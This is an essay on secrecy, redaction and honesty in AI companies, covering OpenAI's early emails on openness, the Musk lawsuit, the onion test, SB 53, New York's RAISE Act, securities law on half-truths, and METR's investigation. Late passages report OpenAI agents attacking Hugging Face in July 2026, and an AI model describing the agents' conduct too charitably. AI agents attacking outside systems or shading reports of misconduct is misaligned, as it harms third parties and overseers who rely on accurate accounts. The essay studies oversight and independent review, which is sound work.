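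A grantmaker at another biosecurity funder replied that dangerous information was only one cause of the silence. Writing things up also took time, openness might affect relations with prospective donors, and there were public relations to consider. The grantmaker thought these obstacles were easier to overcome than the real hazards, and wanted to overcome them. This candid answer is useful evidence because outsiders see the same silence whatever the reason for it. The hazard can therefore hide other motives even when nobody is using it as a pretext.

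### Sutskever's email about openness

OpenAI's early emails contain both an argument based on danger and one based on self-interest. The company began as a nonprofit in December 2015, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. The announcement didn't mention any plan to become less open.

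The emails appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. On 2 January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted congratulated Musk on landing a rocket. Musk and his colleagues had been praising open-source AI in interviews, but the writer thought their approach might actually increase the danger, and sent a link to a blog post on the subject. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director.

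Sutskever replied within the hour that the blog post was about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system becomes vastly more capable in a very short time. He argued that if this happened, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing all of OpenAI's work would make it easy for an unscrupulous person with enormous computing power to build an unsafe system. So it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer. He wrote that the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

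The hazard argument in this email is an ordinary one about technical methods and a person who might misuse them. OpenAI could state it publicly without defeating its purpose, and Brockman soon did. In March 2016 a fact-checker at *Wired* asked him whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. His draft answer, which Musk approved, said that giving research away was best in the short term but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. The article published that spring said that OpenAI might not release everything. The launch announcement had left out this reservation, but the company didn't hide it for long. The founders had also considered it before the launch. In November 2015 Altman had planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

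The remark about recruitment is harder to defend. Brockman told *Wired* that OpenAI would do whatever most benefited the world, without mentioning hiring. A scientist who turned down a higher salary elsewhere because he believed in open research would have wanted to know that Sutskever valued openness as a way to recruit people like him, and expected to reduce it later. Safety didn't justify keeping that from him, because learning why OpenAI published its papers wouldn't help anyone build an unsafe AI. The email shows a motive that a candidate might have missed, but nothing in the thread shows that Sutskever or Musk meant to deceive applicants, and a company could say openly that publishing helps it hire.

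TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded that the company's openness was "mostly a recruiting tactic", which is too strong a conclusion to draw from one bracketed remark in a quick reply. A December 2015 message from Musk gives it some support, since he told Altman that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent. But he was talking about an announcement, and people can advertise a principle to applicants while also believing in it.

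The email became public because Musk sued. In his complaint, he called OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). In its reply, OpenAI (2024) quoted Sutskever's message and Musk's "Yup" to show that Musk had understood that the mission didn't require open-sourcing AGI. The email is good evidence of that, but much weaker evidence of what donors, applicants or the public understood, since they hadn't seen it.

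In the main text of its reply, OpenAI also replaced the quotation's remark about recruitment with an ellipsis. This is a mild case of selective disclosure, because the company also released the longer version and TheWrap quoted the missing words that same week.

The trial in the spring of 2026 didn't settle whether OpenAI had broken a promise, because the jurors did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk's lawyer argued that the founding charter required the company to open-source its technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. A lawyer for the defendants replied that Musk had given his $38 million without conditions, Michigan Public (2026) reported. On 18 May an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict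 and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

The lawsuit produced another email, which Willison (2026) reprinted. In October 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a language model, roughly as capable as GPT-3, that people could run on their own computers. He hoped to do it before the rival company Stability or anyone else did. He expected the release to discourage rivals from publishing similarly capable models and to make it harder for newcomers to raise money.

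Altman wrote this more than six years after Sutskever's email, so it can't show what Sutskever was thinking in 2016. Altman may also have wanted fewer powerful models in circulation for safety reasons. But his email does show that a company can gain from openness as well as from secrecy, and that its leaders can weigh those gains when they decide what to release. Both emails became public only because of a lawsuit. If OpenAI had told the public only that it was withholding a model because the model was dangerous, outsiders couldn't have known whether competition had also influenced the decision.

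## Rules that allow redaction and forbid falsehood

Outsiders could have judged OpenAI's secrecy better if the company had been required to state, each time, what kind of information it was withholding and why. Some rules now require roughly this. They let people hide a dangerous method but forbid them to mislead anyone about what they are hiding.

### The onion test

*The Onion Test for Personal and Institutional Honesty* (Messinger and Critch, 2022) compares a person or organisation to an onion. Strangers see only the outer layer, while friends and senior staff see further in. The onion is honest if each layer "hides but does not mislead about the information hidden within". People who get closer learn new facts, but the kinds of fact shouldn't shock them. In one example, someone says she usually keeps her health private. She passes the test if a friend later learns that she has gout and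 diabetes, but fails if he learns that she deals cocaine, because her remark about her health didn't warn him that she was also hiding crimes.

Suppose the researcher tells her funder, "I have some unpublished training methods that I think are too dangerous to release." He later joins her group and learns about the shortcut. He didn't know the details, but he knew she had secrets of that kind, so she passes. Suppose he also discovers that she wants all AI development stopped and chooses her projects with that in mind. She fails because he thought her secrets were purely technical, even though everything she told him was true. She could have passed by adding, "I also keep my views on AI policy to myself."

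The result depends on what other people expect. If every funder knew that researchers hide their politics, she wouldn't have needed to warn him. One reader of the post objected to the cocaine example because people already assume that others will keep quiet about their crimes. A speaker can easily misjudge such expectations, because people tend to overestimate how much others can guess about them.

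Critch, who proposed the idea, thinks that people and institutions gradually clear their outer layers of anything that might offend, which leaves the more offensive facts underneath. He writes that he has used the model since 2008 and hasn't lied since. Messinger uses it more modestly, asking what on the inside would shock an outsider and then looking for a way to prevent the shock.

The onion test allows silence and refusals to answer, as long as nobody mistakes them for good news. It catches lies and selective disclosure that hides a whole category of secrets, but it barely addresses how extreme the secrets are. A reviewer gave the example of a friend who keeps her finances private. The reviewer might keep paying for her dinner because he thinks she is poor, and be annoyed to learn that she is rich. Similarly, a legislator who hears "I keep my risk estimate private" knows the speaker is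 withholding an estimate, but can't tell whether it is 1% or 60%.

The same reviewer thought that passing the test consistently takes the same effort as glomarizing (refusing to confirm or deny), because a speaker has to consider what she would have said if the facts were different. Messinger suspects that glomarizing will sometimes not be enough, and that an unskilled person who worries too much about integrity will reveal that she has a secret.

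Another reader asked how to apply the test to information hazards, and suggested warning people that one won't share anything whose spread would harm the world. Someone replied that this sounded patronising and gave no idea what the hidden information was like. The second complaint is more serious, because a warning this broad could cover a pathogen, a training method or an embarrassing email, and hardly any discovery would then surprise anyone. The researcher does better by naming the subject, which she can usually do safely.

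Only people who reach an inner layer can enforce the test, and by then they have already relied on the outer one. A shocked funder can withdraw his money, but the legislator may never reach that layer. Organisations also tend to let in people who won't mind what they find, so an organisation could fail the test for years without any insider being shocked enough to complain.

### California's SB 53

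California has written a similar rule into law for companies that build the most powerful AI models. *California SB 53* (2025) covers "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and puts further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A frontier developer may not make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk. A large developer must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead people about whether it is following that framework. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only cases where the model gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack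 or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

SB 53's ban doesn't apply to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so an executive who sincerely believes a model is safe but hasn't read the test results may still break the law. Under the standard philosophical definition of lying, he hasn't lied, but Sartre's prisoner has, even though he accidentally told the truth. SB 53 has no penalty for a statement the speaker disbelieves if it turns out to be true and misleads nobody. California's legislators wanted the public to have accurate information, and the speaker's state of mind matters mainly as an excuse.

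A company may redact the documents it publishes under the act only where this is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It may not redact them merely to avoid embarrassment. It must describe what kind of material it removed and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for the redaction permits, and keep the full text for five years. If the researcher's shortcut appeared in such a document, her employer could black it out and write, "We have removed two paragraphs about a training method because it would help others build dangerous systems." Readers would then know what kind of information was missing, as the onion test requires.

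The list of reasons covers commercial interests as well as danger, since a trade secret may be harmless. A company has to state its reason, so it can't leave readers to assume that it withheld a commercial secret for the public's safety, though it could still give a false reason. The act doesn't require anyone to inspect the full text, or the company to release it after five years. A passage withheld as dangerous in 2026 might be harmless by 2032, but the company may have destroyed it before anyone could check whether it had ever been dangerous.

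Only California's Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty, and only against large developers. The act also forbids smaller frontier developers from misleading the public, but it sets no fine for them. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for any large developer. An earlier version set the maximum at $10 million and had no good-faith exception, according to a bill analysis from the California State Assembly.

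The Attorney General would probably need internal documents or a witness to prove that a company's optimism was insincere. The act makes witnesses easier to find by protecting employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to think the company has broken the act, they can report it to the Attorney General, and the company may not punish them or silence them by contract.

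A reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that the law's ban on misleading statements would make companies avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, because silence is legally safer. The act partly prevents this. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, though the public can't obtain those summaries. But the act doesn't require chief executives to discuss extinction in interviews, and their lawyers may now advise them not to.

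The law also doesn't cover most statements about aims and timelines. A laboratory that expects human-level AI in 2031 but publishes a forecast of 2034 could argue that the date isn't a statement about catastrophic risk. However, a large developer couldn't quietly drop a promise to pause that is part of its published framework, because it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. SB 53 doesn't apply to an independent researcher who lies to a legislator, because she isn't a frontier developer.

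### New York's version

New York's governor signed the first version of the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated replacement in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's rules on false statements and redactions almost word for word. The differences are mostly in enforcement.

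| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Banned, except when reasonable and in good faith | The same |
| Redactions | Allowed on listed grounds, with a description, a justification and five years' storage | The same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can seek it | The Attorney General | The Attorney General |
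| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |

New York also requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each part of its framework, while California only requires a description of its approach. New York's wording leaves a company slightly less room to mislead by being vague. Neither state's fines would worry a company with billions in revenue, though a public finding that it had lied about catastrophic risk might do it far more harm by driving away customers and staff.

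### Half-truths and silence in securities law

For decades, judges have distinguished misleading statements from silence in securities cases. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an omission can support a claim under SEC Rule 10b-5(b) only if it makes a statement misleading.

Macquarie owned a business that stored liquids, including No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains about 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule limiting the sulphur in ships' fuel to 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 fuel oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%. Moab, an investor, sued, arguing that a separate regulation required Macquarie to disclose known trends likely to affect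 its income, and that its silence therefore broke Rule 10b-5(b), an anti-fraud rule.

That rule forbids untrue statements of important facts. It also forbids leaving out an important fact that listeners need in order not to be misled by the "statements made". The Court therefore held unanimously that an investor who sues over an omission must point to a statement that the omission made misleading. Under this rule, investors can sue over half-truths, which "state the truth only so far as it goes, while omitting critical qualifying information". They can't sue over a pure omission, in which a company stays silent "in circumstances that do not give any particular meaning to that silence" (quoted in Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions"*). The juror in *Meza* could not have used this defense, because keeping his hand down meant answering no.

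Unlike Carson, the Court kept the duty to disclose separate from deception, because a company can break that duty without making anything it has said misleading. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the markets, can still punish a company for leaving out what its regulations require. Another statute makes companies liable for omitting required facts from a registration statement, which they file before selling new shares to the public.

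Suppose a large, publicly traded AI company is releasing a model. The company's tests show that the model can carry out cyberattacks on its own but can't help anyone make a biological weapon.

| What the company does | Can investors sue under Rule 10b-5(b)? | Does it break SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing about the tests | No | Yes, because it has to publish a summary of the results |
| Says, "We never discuss test results." | Probably not | Yes, for the same reason |
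| Says only, "The model can't help anyone make a biological weapon." | Possibly, if this leads investors to think it found nothing else | Yes |
| Says, "We found no dangerous abilities." | Possibly | Yes, and the good-faith exception is unlikely to help |

(Investors would also have to prove the other elements of fraud, including that the finding mattered to them.)

The third row covers the researcher's method of giving a legislator five reassuring truths. Securities law treats this much like a lie if the omission is important enough, and the victims in the land negotiations judged it the same way. But the anti-fraud rule alone gives a company a reason to say as little as possible. A rule against half-truths works better alongside a duty to report, because the company then has to report and can't leave out facts that would make the report misleading.

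The rule concerns the buying and selling of securities, so a legislator who writes a bad law after hearing a company's half-truth has no claim under it unless he also bought the company's shares.

### METR at OpenAI

A redaction notice can be false, and a reader who can't see the missing passage can't check it. An outsider who reads the passage in confidence can report whether the notice is accurate without revealing the passage's contents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did something close to this after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning.

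OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. It could remove any other non-public information from their report, and the two sides tried to agree on wording to show readers what was missing. For example, a bracketed note marks where OpenAI removed details of how its internal model had been trained. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions, apart from redactions the report mentions. If OpenAI had deleted a major finding and refused to let the investigators mention the gap, they couldn't honestly have made that statement, and its absence would have warned careful readers.

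Most of the redactions they explain protected OpenAI's intellectual property. OpenAI also limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased other passages and marked the paraphrases. The case shows that a company can let outsiders check its commercial secrets without making those secrets public. It is weaker evidence about hazardous information, but the same procedure should work for a dangerous method. A reviewer could read the researcher's shortcut and publish only whether it exists, whether it is as dangerous as she claims, and whether leaving it out changes her other conclusions.

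The investigators also tested whether OpenAI had shown them enough records. The first set contained only about 285 runs, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the set's limitations, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much larger one. The investigators then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the run that had produced each one. They concluded that their records included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages.

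If the agents behind 5% of the messages had been missing, the chance that a random sample of 100 messages contained none of theirs would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the missing agents were behind only 1% of the messages, the chance would be 37%, so the sample could easily have contained no sign of a gap that small. The method also assumes that the messages are complete, and OpenAI had supplied those too.

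OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators agreed to answer seven questions. These didn't include how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a broader pattern. The investigators couldn't question the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI had also blocked its own researchers from using it. Because the records were so long, the investigators relied heavily on AI to read them, using the model behind most of the remaining agents. That model sometimes described the agents' conduct too charitably.

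One reader of the *Brief independent investigation* on LessWrong argued that nobody should call it independent, because OpenAI could edit the report and decide whether to invite the same people again. METR had admitted that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced how it drafted and redacted the report, though it stood by its conclusions. OpenAI didn't pay METR but gave it about $400,000 worth of free model use for the work. Another reader noted that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more data. Both readers are right, since the investigation revealed a good deal that OpenAI might not have published on its own, but only about the questions OpenAI had agreed to.

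A reviewer's approval is stronger evidence the less often he approves bad claims. Suppose the legislator thinks that half of a company's safety redactions hide real hazards and the rest are pretexts, and that the reviewer approves all the genuine redactions. If the reviewer also approves 5% of the pretexts, his approval raises the chance that a redaction is genuine from 50% to 95%. If he approves 30% of them because he wants the company to invite him back, the chance rises only to 77%. If he approves everything, it stays at 50%.

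### Embedded evaluators

Reviewers who work inside a company permanently could catch more than visitors who come after an accident. The news agency ANI reported that in September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. These evaluators wouldn't need to wait for a company to schedule their visits. They could compare its public statements with its internal documents and notice, for example, if a forecast published as 2034 was 2031 in an internal memo.

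This would catch falsehood and selective disclosure, including some about timelines that the state laws probably miss. If the evaluator may report that something important is missing, the company would also gain less by staying silent. He could miss anything people discuss only in private conversation. He would also be another person who could leak a dangerous method, which, by Conjecture's arithmetic, is a reason to have only a few carefully chosen evaluators.

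He needs the right to publish his conclusions, and some protection if the company dislikes them. If the company can dismiss him or edit what he writes, it can weaken the check whenever it matters most. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for investigations that trace misbehaviour to specific training runs and assess whether the developer's remedies would work. METR thinks these could take weeks or months, so a company under pressure to release its next model has an obvious reason to refuse them.

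The LessWrong reader who disputed METR's independence wanted legislators to consider requiring access after serious incidents, on the model of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes. California and New York don't require such access, but they do require large developers to describe their approach to using outside assessors and to report how much outsiders were involved in assessing each new model. A company could apparently comply by truthfully reporting that no outsider had taken part.
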